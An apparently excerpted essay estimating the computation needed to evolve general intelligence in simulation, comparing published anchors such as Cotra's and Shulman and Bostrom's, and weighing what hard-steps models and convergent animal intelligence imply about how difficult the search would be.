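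where f(x) is what the inner search contributes. Ready-made responses have to share the effort, while the inner search works in every situation, so its advantage grows with N.

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is √x. The best amount to use for the inner search is 0.25 with one situation, 25 with 10 situations, and all 100 with 20. Some experiments fit this pattern. In *AutoML-Zero*, evolution discovered gradient descent with 100 tasks but not with one. *Born to Learn* describes a 1991 experiment by Fontanari and Meir in which learning rules evolved on more tasks did better on new ones.

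A searching agent must also be reachable by small steps, because evolution and gradient descent both move that way. The square-root function makes this look too easy, because it gives the largest gain for the first bit of effort spent on an inner search. For a learner with several interdependent parts, the benefit is closer to a function that stays at zero until x reaches 30 and then jumps to 10. With 10 situations, an agent with only ready-made responses scores 10, a searcher just below the threshold scores 7, and a complete searcher scores 17. With 100 situations, the scores are 1, 0.7 and 10.7.

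Greater diversity has made the complete searcher far better than its rivals, but in both cases the incomplete searcher scores 30% less than an agent with no inner search. Adding more tasks increases the advantage of complete search without necessarily making it easier to evolve. Diversity makes it easier only if some of the new tasks reward an incomplete searcher, just as the depleting rewards helped exploration evolve.

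Hubinger and colleagues add that the agent needs enough capacity to contain a search procedure, and that a preference for simple agents favours search because a short procedure can replace a long list of responses. Memory that lasts from one step to the next should also help. Penalties on running time can work against search, since looking up a stored response is usually faster than working one out. Simulated worlds often impose such a penalty unintentionally. For example, an agent that stops to compare plans may lose its food to a neighbour that has already moved.

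## Estimates of the computation needed to evolve general intelligence

An agent that learns has to live long enough to use what it learns, and the simulator has to compute every step of that life. The cost of a whole search is roughly

population × generations × trials × steps per life × (cost of brain + cost of world),

where the two costs in brackets are for one agent and one time step. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures a computer's speed. The two are easy to confuse, and published estimates of evolution's computation use both.

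### A small search and a large one

In the foraging experiment with hidden poison, each fixed-weight run tested 500 networks per generation for 350 generations, with eight trials of 750 steps per network. That makes 1.4 million trials and about 1.05 billion network steps. If a network has 50 connections, each needing one multiplication and one addition, it takes 100 FLOP per step. If updating the robot's position and its distance from walls and food takes another 400 FLOP per step, the whole run takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A processor core doing 10 billion operations per second would finish in under a minute and spend four-fifths of that time simulating the world.

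The second case in the table is invented to show which terms matter most. Its agents have to learn a model of their world from experience, which takes a simulated year at ten steps per second. A population of 1,000 agents evolves for 10,000 generations, and each agent lives one life in each of ten worlds. Running a brain takes 10¹² FLOP per step, including learning, and simulating each agent's share of the world takes another 10¹¹.

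| | Foraging experiment | Invented case | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives (population × generations × trials) | 1.4 million | 100 million | 71 times |
| Steps per life | 750 | 315 million | 420,000 times |
| FLOP per step | 500 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 2.2 billion times |
| Total FLOP | 5 × 10¹¹ | 3.5 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁶ times |

Longer lives and larger brains account for nearly all of the increase. Nobody knows whether 100 million lives would be enough or whether it would take 100 trillion, so researchers have used natural history to estimate the number.

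### Neurons over a billion years

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) asked how fast a computer would have to be to repeat the evolution of nervous systems within a year. They counted neurons instead of organisms because a fitness test for intelligence probably has to simulate brains as they develop and learn. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly (10⁵), there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. This estimate is generous because many small insects have only a few thousand neurons. They multiplied it by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵. Humans add little to this total, since before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

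Simulating a billion years in one year means running a billion times faster than real time. The required speed is therefore 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × c, or 10³⁴c, where c is the FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron in real time. The value of c depends on how detailed the neuron model is.

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron (c) | Speed needed, FLOP/s | Total over the year, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
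| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Realistic neuron in many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The top of the range matches their inputs, but the bottom is a thousand times too low, since it would need a neuron model that takes 0.001 FLOP/s. The fastest computer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and they assumed that speeds rise tenfold every 6.7 years. A century of that growth gives about 10³¹ FLOP/s, which is just about enough to reach the published low end. They say that a century would not close the gap, which is correct if the low end is corrected to 10³⁴ FLOP/s.

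The last column gives the total computation, which is each speed multiplied by the 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year. The total doesn't depend on how long the run lasts, because a ten-year run needs a tenth of the speed. Only the totals can be compared with other estimates.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

The best-known total comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such software with the methods of 2020, using six biological quantities as reference points. One of them, the evolution anchor, is all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons:

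10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The first number comes from the age of the animal kingdom, about 600 million years. This is closer to 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds, so the product without rounding is about 2 × 10⁴¹. The other two numbers describe nematodes, tiny worms. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are alive at any time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so 10⁴ FLOP/s allows slightly more than one operation per synapse per second. Cotra's figures assign 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to each person, so the 7 billion people alive today perform almost as much computation as all the nematodes. But large brains were rare for most of the period, so Cotra treated the average ancestor as a worm.

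The anchor, at 10⁴¹ FLOP, is just below the lowest total in the table above. The two calculations agree only if simulating a neuron takes very little computation. Cotra's worms perform 10²⁵ FLOP every second, the same as Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁵ neurons at 1 FLOP/s each. If each neuron takes 1,000 FLOP/s, as in Shulman and Bostrom's very simple neuron model, their total is 3,000 times Cotra's.

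Cotra meant the anchor as both a central estimate of past neural computation and a cautious estimate of what engineers might need. The report gives a 90% probability that this much computation or less would be enough. Cotra expected engineers to do better than natural selection but did not lower the figure, partly to make up for what it left out, such as the chemistry inside early animals with very few neurons.

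### Adding the cost of the world

The anchor includes the formula's term for the computation done by neurons but omits the term for their environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that neurons respond to stimuli, so a simulation also has to compute the world that supplies them. A program that plays Go, for example, has to keep track of the board as well as run its network. Sempere suggests that simulating the environment could require anywhere from the computation used by the video game Minecraft, about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, to that needed to simulate a whole planet as finely as weather services simulate the atmosphere.

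Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, estimate how much this objection matters. By their rounding, running the hardware for Minecraft for a billion years takes about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running an atmospheric simulation at 4.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s takes about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They left the anchor unchanged because both figures are negligible compared with its 10⁴¹ FLOP.

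This reassurance is weak, because the calculation covers only one copy of the world, shared by 10²¹ animals. Divided among them, the computation used for Minecraft would provide one operation per animal every 63 years, and the computation used for the atmosphere would provide one every nine months. Neither is enough to record that an animal has moved. Using as much computation for each animal's surroundings as for its brain would double the anchor to 2 × 10⁴¹. Using as much for each animal's surroundings as Minecraft uses in total would raise it to 5 × 10⁴⁸.

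Sempere quotes a sensible scale from Misha Yagudin for judging such corrections, in which an extra 10% is within the estimate's precision, a factor of ten is a mistake, and a factor of 10¹⁰ is a disaster. The true correction depends on how much detail an evolving mind needs, which nobody has measured. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that might be enough, but gave up because they couldn't find a principled way to decide how large it should be or which other organisms it should include. Winfield similarly argues in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution* that a full accounting has to include coevolution. Humans evolved among predators, prey and parasites that were also evolving, so a simulation of the human lineage alone would leave out much of what shaped it.

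The Meandering Moose blog post *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* takes the objection much further. Natural selection acts on whole organisms in their environments and changes DNA. On this view, there is no special reason to count only neurons, and a true upper bound has to simulate evolution at the level of molecules. The post assumes 10²⁸ atoms per person, 10¹⁰ people, a further factor of 10⁶ for other life and the environment, 10¹⁶ seconds, and one operation per atom per second. It gives a total of 10⁷⁰ FLOP, but the inputs multiply to 10⁶⁰.

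Molecular simulation could take even more computation than the 10⁶⁰ estimate. Standard programs advance about a millionth of a billionth of a second at a time, so they need around 10¹⁵ updates per atom per second, rather than the one update that estimate assumes. The figure is better read as a rough illustration of the computation needed to copy nature in needless detail. Shulman and Bostrom seem right that the best environment for evolving intelligence is unlikely to be the one that imitates nature most closely. For example, a designer can simulate a river that an animal has to cross without simulating the motion of individual water molecules.

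### Limits from the energy that reaches Earth

Ege Erdil based an estimate on energy instead of organisms. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the calculation starts from the 4 × 10²⁴ joules that Earth receives from the sun each year. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is a physical constant. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, the year's energy could erase about 10⁴⁷ bits.

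Erdil then made four deductions, each in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

- two or three because each FLOP takes many bit erasures
- four or five because real systems are far less efficient than the limit
- two or three because most of the energy does nothing for evolution
- two because Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees above absolute zero, not 3

These four deductions leave between 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ FLOP per year. Erdil used 10³⁶, which gives 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. Although Landauer's principle is a strict limit, the deductions are guesses, so the result is an estimate and not a bound.

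Ahuja and Schmidt used the energy efficiency of human computation instead of Landauer's limit. They reasoned that people get more computation from a joule than the planet does on average, since about half of all sunlight is reflected into space or absorbed by the atmosphere. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the available energy by the energy a human uses per FLOP. This gives upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP counting the whole body's energy use and 6 × 10⁴⁰ counting only the brain's. Their best guesses are lower, at about 2 × 10³⁷ and 9 × 10³⁷ respectively.

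These bounds are less certain than they look. A body uses about 100 watts, so if its brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, each operation uses 10⁻¹³ joules. A billion years of sunlight, at 4 × 10³³ joules, could then power 4 × 10⁴⁶ operations, two million times the published bound. The brain's 20 watts give a similar discrepancy. Both bounds hold only if no more than about one joule in two to three million was used for computing, and that share is uncertain.

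The brain's computing speed is also uncertain. Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy drew on more than 30 experts and four estimation methods. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the estimates run from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and the energy bounds rise or fall in proportion. They also point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. A faithful simulation of evolution could therefore need more computation than even a secure energy bound allows for evolution itself.

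| Calculation | Total FLOP | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, corrected | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 4 × 10⁵¹ | Estimates of neural computation, by neuron model |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | Central estimate of neural computation |
| Erdil | 10⁴⁵ | Rough estimate from sunlight |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, whole body | 2 × 10³⁷ | Best guess |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, whole body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | Claimed upper bound |
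| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain alone | 9 × 10³⁷ | Best guess |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain alone | 6 × 10⁴⁰ | Claimed upper bound |
| Meandering Moose, corrected | 10⁶⁰ | Illustration of molecular simulation |

All of these figures assume that one planet's history was enough, though observation selection effects make that hard to judge.

### What an engineer could save

Engineers would not have to repeat evolution exactly. Shulman and Bostrom list many ways natural selection is inefficient at producing intelligence. It acts on immune systems and digestion as well as brains, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. In a dangerous environment, an animal may die before it gains much from its ability to learn. An engineer could select only for cognition, using tests that gradually get harder. Cotra adds that luck strongly affects which animals breed, and that natural populations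 are as large as their food supply allows, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need.

The estimates already account for some of these savings. For instance, an engineer doesn't have to evolve the chemistry of living cells, but estimates based on neuron counts don't include that computation anyway.

How much a smaller population reduces the number of births needed depends on the fitness landscape. In the earlier asexual example, a population of one million takes less than twice as many generations per improvement as a population of one billion, so it needs about 580 times fewer births. But if a skill needs several mutations that are useless separately, the expected number of births is the same for any population size.

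Stronger selection helps in a similar way. A mutation that raises the number of offspring by 10% spreads about a hundred times as fast as one that raises it by 0.1%, so a test that rewards only cognition could reduce the number of generations needed by two orders of magnitude. But agents may exploit the test, a problem that can't arise with natural selection.

Abstract worlds need even less computation. Shulman and Bostrom mention theorem-proving and simple game tournaments, where simulating the world may take only a few operations per step. They also expect that a good test could take far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life. This is plausible for reflexes, since a few seconds can show whether an agent avoids an obstacle, but less plausible for learning, which has to happen before anyone can measure it. Simpler worlds also tend to reward fewer skills, which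 was already a problem in Tierra and JaxLife.

Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that they have no good basis for adding up these savings, which they say could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Savings of those sizes would reduce Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶ FLOP.

Existing experiments count against the last of these. A run of the genetic algorithm that played Atari games in 2017 could use about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP and produced a network that played one game. That search wasn't designed to produce general intelligence, so its result doesn't rule out such a large reduction in computation, but anyone who expects one has to explain what a search of similar size would do so differently.

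Another of Cotra's six reference points, the genome anchor, suggests a figure for a well-designed search. It assumes a brain that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and a format with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Each test lasts about five simulated years on average. One test per number would take

10¹⁶ FLOP/s × 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds × 7.5 × 10⁸ tests ≈ 10³³ FLOP,

about the same as the median that Cotra reached with a more careful rule for the number of tests. Evolution would probably need more. If selection keeps half the population and gains at most one bit per life, filling 750 million bytes takes at least 6 billion lives and about 10³⁴ FLOP. Much of the human genome has nothing to do with intelligence, so this could be too high, but it assumes that selection never wastes a bit.

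Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a format this compact, because they would need to know a lot about how genes build a brain. A commenter on the essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* gave a similar figure. The commenter thought that slow progress in training systems to learn had raised the amount of computation a fully automated approach would likely need from about 10²⁸ operations to about 10³³.

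### Long lives and few selections

A search also takes time, and adding computers can't always shorten it. Byrnes argues in the same essay that the time needed would rule out an evolution-like approach in practice. If every agent starts without knowledge, as animals mostly do, each must live long enough to build a common-sense model of the world. Humans take years to do that, and early versions of a general learner would barely work. Byrnes therefore expects each life to take at least weeks or months of real time, and quite possibly more than a year.

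If each agent's life takes a month, a ten-year project allows 120 generations. Picking the best of 1,000 agents each time gains at most 10 bits per generation, or 1,200 bits in total. With year-long lives and ten agents per generation, the total is only about 33 bits. Byrnes thinks no programmer would wait decades for so little. People would examine each result, work out what went wrong and change the design themselves, leaving the search to tune a few settings.

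Running more agents at once can give the search more information. If a million agents live in parallel and half of them breed, 120 generations could supply up to 120 million bits. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, such a project would take about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. However, parallel trials supply much less information than successive ones when the program keeps only the winner. Picking the best of 2,000 agents gives 11 bits, while 1,000 successive choices between two agents can give 1,000 bits from the same number of lives. Ahuja and Schmidt quote John Schulman making the same point. Evolution strategies and recombination make better use of parallel trials because they combine information from many agents.

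Simulated lives can also run faster than real time. Cotra notes that researchers choose how many steps a network takes per second, and expects that training with long lives would need thousands per second. If an agent that normally takes ten steps per second took 10,000, a one-year life would last about nine hours, and 10,000 generations would fit into ten years. The total computation would stay the same, but a brain of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need hardware capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Byrnes accepts that no law of physics prevents a machine from learning about the world in a millisecond, so the argument depends on a judgement about likely hardware and early designs.

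A third possibility is to score only the start of each life. Evolution then favours whatever learns fastest at first, which may not learn the most in the end. In the *AutoML-Zero* experiments, for example, the learning methods that evolved depended on how long training lasted.

Offspring could also inherit what their parents learned. Byrnes considers this reasonable but thinks people would have to design the part of the agent that stores knowledge, which would settle much of how the agent works. A commenter suggests letting evolution select which parts of a parent's trained brain to copy. Byrnes replies that the learning method and the learned content may be so mixed together that a program could easily copy the wrong parts.

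The argument about time rests on a more general one about which problems suit automated search. According to Byrnes, it works best for algorithms that take little computation to run but are too complicated for people to write, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms suit it less well because they take a lot of computation to run and are based on fairly simple principles.

The second half of this claim also supports the opposing view, because a simple algorithm takes few bits to specify. One commenter objects to the essay by citing a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues for better reinforcement learning rules. Byrnes replies that the search determined at most 104 bits of the system, and that people had to write the rest, probably thousands of lines of code. So a few hundred bits can be enough to improve a learning method when people have supplied the surrounding design. The argument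 from long lives is much stronger against a search that has to invent everything than against one that starts from such a design.

### The distance from current training runs

The research group Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt use this figure for comparison. The largest training runs have grown since then, so the last column of the table is based on a hypothetical run 1,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

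| Search | Total FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | Multiple of a run 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case with year-long lives | 3.5 × 10²⁸ | 1,700 | 1.7 |
| Cotra's genome anchor | 10³³ | 5 × 10⁷ | 50,000 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt's lower best guess | 2 × 10³⁷ | 10¹² | 10⁹ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹² |
| Shulman and Bostrom, very simple neurons | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁶ |

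Cotra's figures imply that the world's nematodes perform as much computation in two seconds as GPT-4's training did. Ahuja and Schmidt find this hard to take seriously, since it seems to imply that GPT-4 should be no more capable than anything two seconds of worm evolution could produce. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that evolution's total computation predicts how much other methods need. It is weaker evidence that an evolutionary search would need little computation, because GPT-4 learned by gradient descent from text that people had written.

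Without large savings, repeating natural evolution would therefore take far more computation than even a training run much larger than GPT-4's. If engineers could reduce Cotra's anchor by 10 orders of magnitude, the search would still take about 500 times as much computation as the larger run in the table. With a reduction of 13 orders, it would take about half as much as that run. Shulman and Bostrom's range of 5 to 25 orders includes both possibilities, and it is wider than the gap between Cotra's anchor and the larger run.

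## What human evolution shows about the difficulty of the search

Computing estimates based on Earth's past assume that one such history is enough to produce general intelligence. The main reason for thinking so is that evolution has already done it once. Shulman and Bostrom set out the argument roughly like this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process.
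3. Before long, computers will be able to carry out as much selection as happened on Earth.
4. So a simulated search will be able to produce human-level intelligence.

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have defended arguments of this type. Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects achieved long before people did.

Few people dispute the first premise, and the third depends on the FLOP estimates. The second is the weakest, because it relies on a single success to conclude that success was likely. Some versions of the argument leave out the simulation and conclude that engineers will find some way to build intelligence because the problem can't be that hard, but these versions need the second premise too.

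### Why a single success is weak evidence

Every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether intelligence evolves on one in ten planets that have life or only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar. People could have evolved on a planet without bats or dolphins, so finding sonar on Earth is some evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve. Finding intelligence on Earth isn't the same kind of evidence, because people could only have found themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved.

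Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly selected from some group of observers, such as all members of civilisations. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), they should also favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist.

Suppose a million planets have life. On the easy hypothesis, 100,000 of them develop a civilisation. On the hard hypothesis, only one does. The civilisations are all the same size, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely.

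| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 50% |
| Civilisations | 100,000 | 1 |
| Share of civilisations that find intelligence on their planet | 100% | 100% |
| Probability afterwards, SSA | 50% | 50% |
| Probability afterwards, SIA | 99.999% | 0.001% |

Under SSA, the existence of human intelligence doesn't change the odds, because both hypotheses predict that every observer will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. This assumes that intelligence evolves on at least one planet even if it is hard to evolve. Under SIA, the easy hypothesis becomes 100,000 times as likely as the hard one, because it predicts 100,000 times as many observers.

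Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the second premise. If the hard hypothesis is that intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, even evidence that favoured it by a trillion trillion to one would make almost no difference. SIA fits best with intelligence that evolves fairly reliably but over billions of years, and with some obstacle that keeps civilisations from spreading or being noticed. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth, and earlier ones might already have colonised it.

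This support has a serious drawback, because anyone who accepts SIA and gives even a small starting probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves has to become certain of it. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) object that SIA would also undermine any scientific result implying fewer observers. A conclusion that hardly depends on biology seems a poor basis for planning a search, so the evidence that counts under SSA deserves more attention. Shulman and Bostrom think this evidence gives the second premise mixed and perhaps moderate support.

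### Clever animals on separate branches

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved among human ancestors, but not that it evolved in other lineages, such as octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. Intelligence also evolved in crows, which split from the human line about 300 million years ago, and in elephants, which split from it about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

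Fixed habits often win in simulations, but on Earth several lineages independently evolved complex learning and tool use. Biologists call this convergent evolution, and it is good evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to these abilities is not extraordinarily hard, although the lineages' shared ancestor may already have been able to learn a little.

Shulman draws three possible conclusions from the cleverness of these animals:

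- Human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve from a worm-like ancestor.
- A very hard step separates apes, crows and octopuses from humans.
- The shared ancestor happened to have a nervous system that was unusually easy to build on.

The last possibility is hard to rule out. Shulman and Bostrom compare it to the evolution of eyes, which developed in many lineages and have very different anatomies. All of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which their common ancestor already had. A lucky feature of early nervous systems could similarly have helped both octopuses and people. Animal intelligence may also work in a way that doesn't extend to human abilities, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess without being a step towards general intelligence.

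No other living species has reached human-level general intelligence, but this is weaker evidence for a hard step than it seems. The first species to do so may prevent others from following by taking over their niche or driving them extinct. Researchers still debate whether modern humans did this to the Neanderthals.

### Hard steps and the time Earth has left

The dates of major events in evolution provide another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that the time humans took to appear was within a factor of two or so of the Sun's total lifetime. Biology and the physics of stars seemed unrelated, so he thought it unlikely that intelligence normally takes about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it normally took far less time, people should have appeared much earlier. He concluded that it normally takes far longer, so intelligence doesn't evolve on most planets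 before their star dies, and where it does evolve, it tends to appear late.

In Carter's model, intelligence requires several hard steps. A hard step is a necessary change whose average waiting time is longer than the planet stays habitable. If n hard steps have to happen in order, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that succeed within their habitable lifetime T, the share that finish by time t is therefore

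(t/T)ⁿ.

Current estimates give Earth roughly another billion years of habitability, so humans appeared about 80% of the way through.

| Hard steps (n) | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 12 | 7% |
| 50 | 0.001% |

Earth's history fits a model with a handful of hard steps well, but not one with hundreds. The model also predicts that the steps are evenly spaced on average. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average date of step m as mT/(n + 1), where n is the number of steps and T is the lifetime. With five steps and a lifetime of 5.6 billion years, the steps come about 930 million years apart on average, with the same average time left after the last one.

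The dates can't show how hard each step was. Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson, in which people try to pick five locks by trial and error within an hour, and only the successes are reported. A lock that takes 100 hours on average, or even a million years, looks much like one that takes one hour, because both opened quickly in every reported success.

In a simulated search, the number of hard steps matters as well as the odds of completing them on one planet. Suppose there are five hard steps, and each takes 100 habitable lifetimes on average. The chance that one planet completes them all within its habitable lifetime is about 0.01⁵/120, or one in 1.2 trillion. Simulating separate planets until one succeeded would take about 1.2 trillion histories, but a single simulation that kept its progress would need only about 500 lifetimes. The single simulation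 would need less than three orders of magnitude more computation than one history of Earth, instead of twelve.

This saving disappears if evolution runs into dead ends. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which the first type of nervous system to evolve fills every available niche and blocks a later type that could have led to human intelligence. If a first type appears quickly on most planets but is rarely the right one, intelligence will be rare without any unusual delay in the fossil record, so we can't detect the problem from timing evidence. This is the problem of narrow solutions on the scale of a planet, and running a simulation for longer wouldn't solve it.

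The dates are more informative about recent evolution. Hard steps tend to be far apart in time, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. This is evidence against a long series of lucky improvements to the human brain, but it is consistent with a single very lucky one.

### Was evolution waiting for oxygen?

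Carter found it hard to think of anything that could have delayed intelligence for billions of years if it was easy to evolve. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reply that Earth's environment caused the delay. They propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that each major change happened once the environment allowed it.

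The main example Mills and colleagues give is oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people can live long-term only where the air has at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen. Mills and colleagues estimate that the atmosphere didn't reliably reach this level until about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history so far. Open fires need even more, about 88% of today's level. On this view, humans appeared late because Earth had only recently become habitable for them.

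The five most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), multicellular animals, and humans. On average, they are about 840 million years apart, as the hard-steps model predicts. Each also seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking them improbable. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations:

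- Other lineages may have made the same change and died out without leaving recognisable fossils.
- The first lineage to make it may have outcompeted any later ones.
- The change may have altered the environment so much that it couldn't happen again. Oxygen, for example, destroyed the chemical conditions in which life began.

The amoeba *Paulinella* shows how easily such evidence could disappear. Biologists long thought that only the ancestors of plants and algae had turned free-living photosynthetic bacteria into a permanent part of their cells. *Paulinella* did so separately 90 to 140 million years ago, and researchers know of only three photosynthetic species. If those species had lived and died out a billion years ago, biologists would not know that this had happened more than once.

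Mills and colleagues say that they have not disproved the hard-steps model. Their account gives a good reason to doubt that steps that happened late must have been improbable, but it doesn't show that the steps were likely, since intelligence could have become possible 400 million years ago and still have been a fluke.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of this idea. Their main analysis covers the transitions to life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and intelligence. It first treats every order of magnitude of waiting time for each transition as equally likely, up to 10 billion billion years. This assumption gives an 18% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. Including the dates of the transitions lowers that probability to 0.03%.

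A modified version of the model made the last two transitions impossible until oxygen levels rose and, for intelligence, until vertebrates lived on land. This shifted the result towards faster evolution, but more than 60% of the probability still went to cases where intelligence has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving. That figure depends heavily on the starting assumption about how long the waits could be. The dates fit a trillion-year wait about as well as a far longer one, so allowing longer waits automatically makes intelligence look rarer. Finding that a transition had happened twice independently would be much stronger evidence, because it would rule out that step being extremely improbable.

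Watson tries to combine the two views by keeping the hard steps and adding the slow changes to Earth that followed them. Photosynthesis may have taken about half a billion years to raise oxygen levels, and more than a billion years passed between the first eukaryotes and large animals. Subtracting 1.5 billion years for these delays from a habitable lifetime of 5.6 billion leaves 4.1 billion for chance events. With one billion habitable years remaining, that suggests about three hard steps, in line with Watson's own result of two or three.

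Telescopes may eventually help settle the dispute. If Mills and colleagues are right, many Earth-like planets that are old enough should have oxygen-rich atmospheres. Watson thinks astronomers probably won't find any, because oxygen-producing photosynthesis was itself a hard step. But finding oxygen elsewhere would reveal little about the later steps, from simple nervous systems to human minds, which matter most for an evolutionary search.

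### Easy and hard paths

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked a related question about the environments in which AI systems learn. Under what he calls the easy paths hypothesis, many environments give general intelligence a large advantage and offer a favourable route to it. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, and most systems get stuck with narrow skills. Ngo had training by gradient descent in mind, but the same question applies to evolution.

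Even when general intelligence would be a large advantage, evolution still needs a route to it, as with the half-built learners in the T-maze. Researchers once expected chess to require general intelligence, and later had similar hopes for Go and StarCraft. In each case they got systems that were good at one game. Ngo suggests that anyone who thinks they have found the right tasks should ask why their prediction is better than those earlier ones. The stagnation of simulated worlds such as Tierra also fits the hard paths hypothesis.

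Ngo proposes a thought experiment to separate the effect of the environment from the disadvantages of a large brain. Suppose an animal species had as many neurons as humans do, but its brain was no larger or heavier than before and used no more energy. Suppose also that its body stayed the same from then on and only its brain could evolve. Ngo asks how many species would become generally intelligent within about 100 million years if people never interfered.

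Ngo expects that most species would not become able to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws, and would probably evolve extra skills suited to their way of life instead. Solitary animals would gain little from communicating, and many species have no limbs suited to complex tools. Others might become so good at exploiting their prey that further intelligence brought no benefit.

Nobody can run this experiment, so it is useful mainly for showing that brain size and energy costs may not be the only obstacles. Clever animals don't settle the matter either, because they share much of their environment and ancestry with humans. If general intelligence requires sexual selection, for example, most animals already meet that requirement, but a simulated population may not.

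Ngo lists circumstances that may have steered human ancestors towards general intelligence:

- large social groups, and the need to coordinate hunts
- the extra calories from meat, especially cooked meat
- sexual selection, including the possibility of infidelity
- long childhoods and lasting bonds with parents
- the benefits of teaching and of noticing when others break social rules
- nimble fingers, a flexible voice and sharp senses

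How discouraging this list is depends on how many of the items are necessary. Suppose there are ten such circumstances, each occurring independently in one lineage out of five. If intelligence needs all ten, only about one lineage in 10 million will have them. If any three are enough, about a third of lineages will have enough. We can't tell from human history which case is closer to the truth, because it shows only that the full combination worked once.

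### Language as a shortcut

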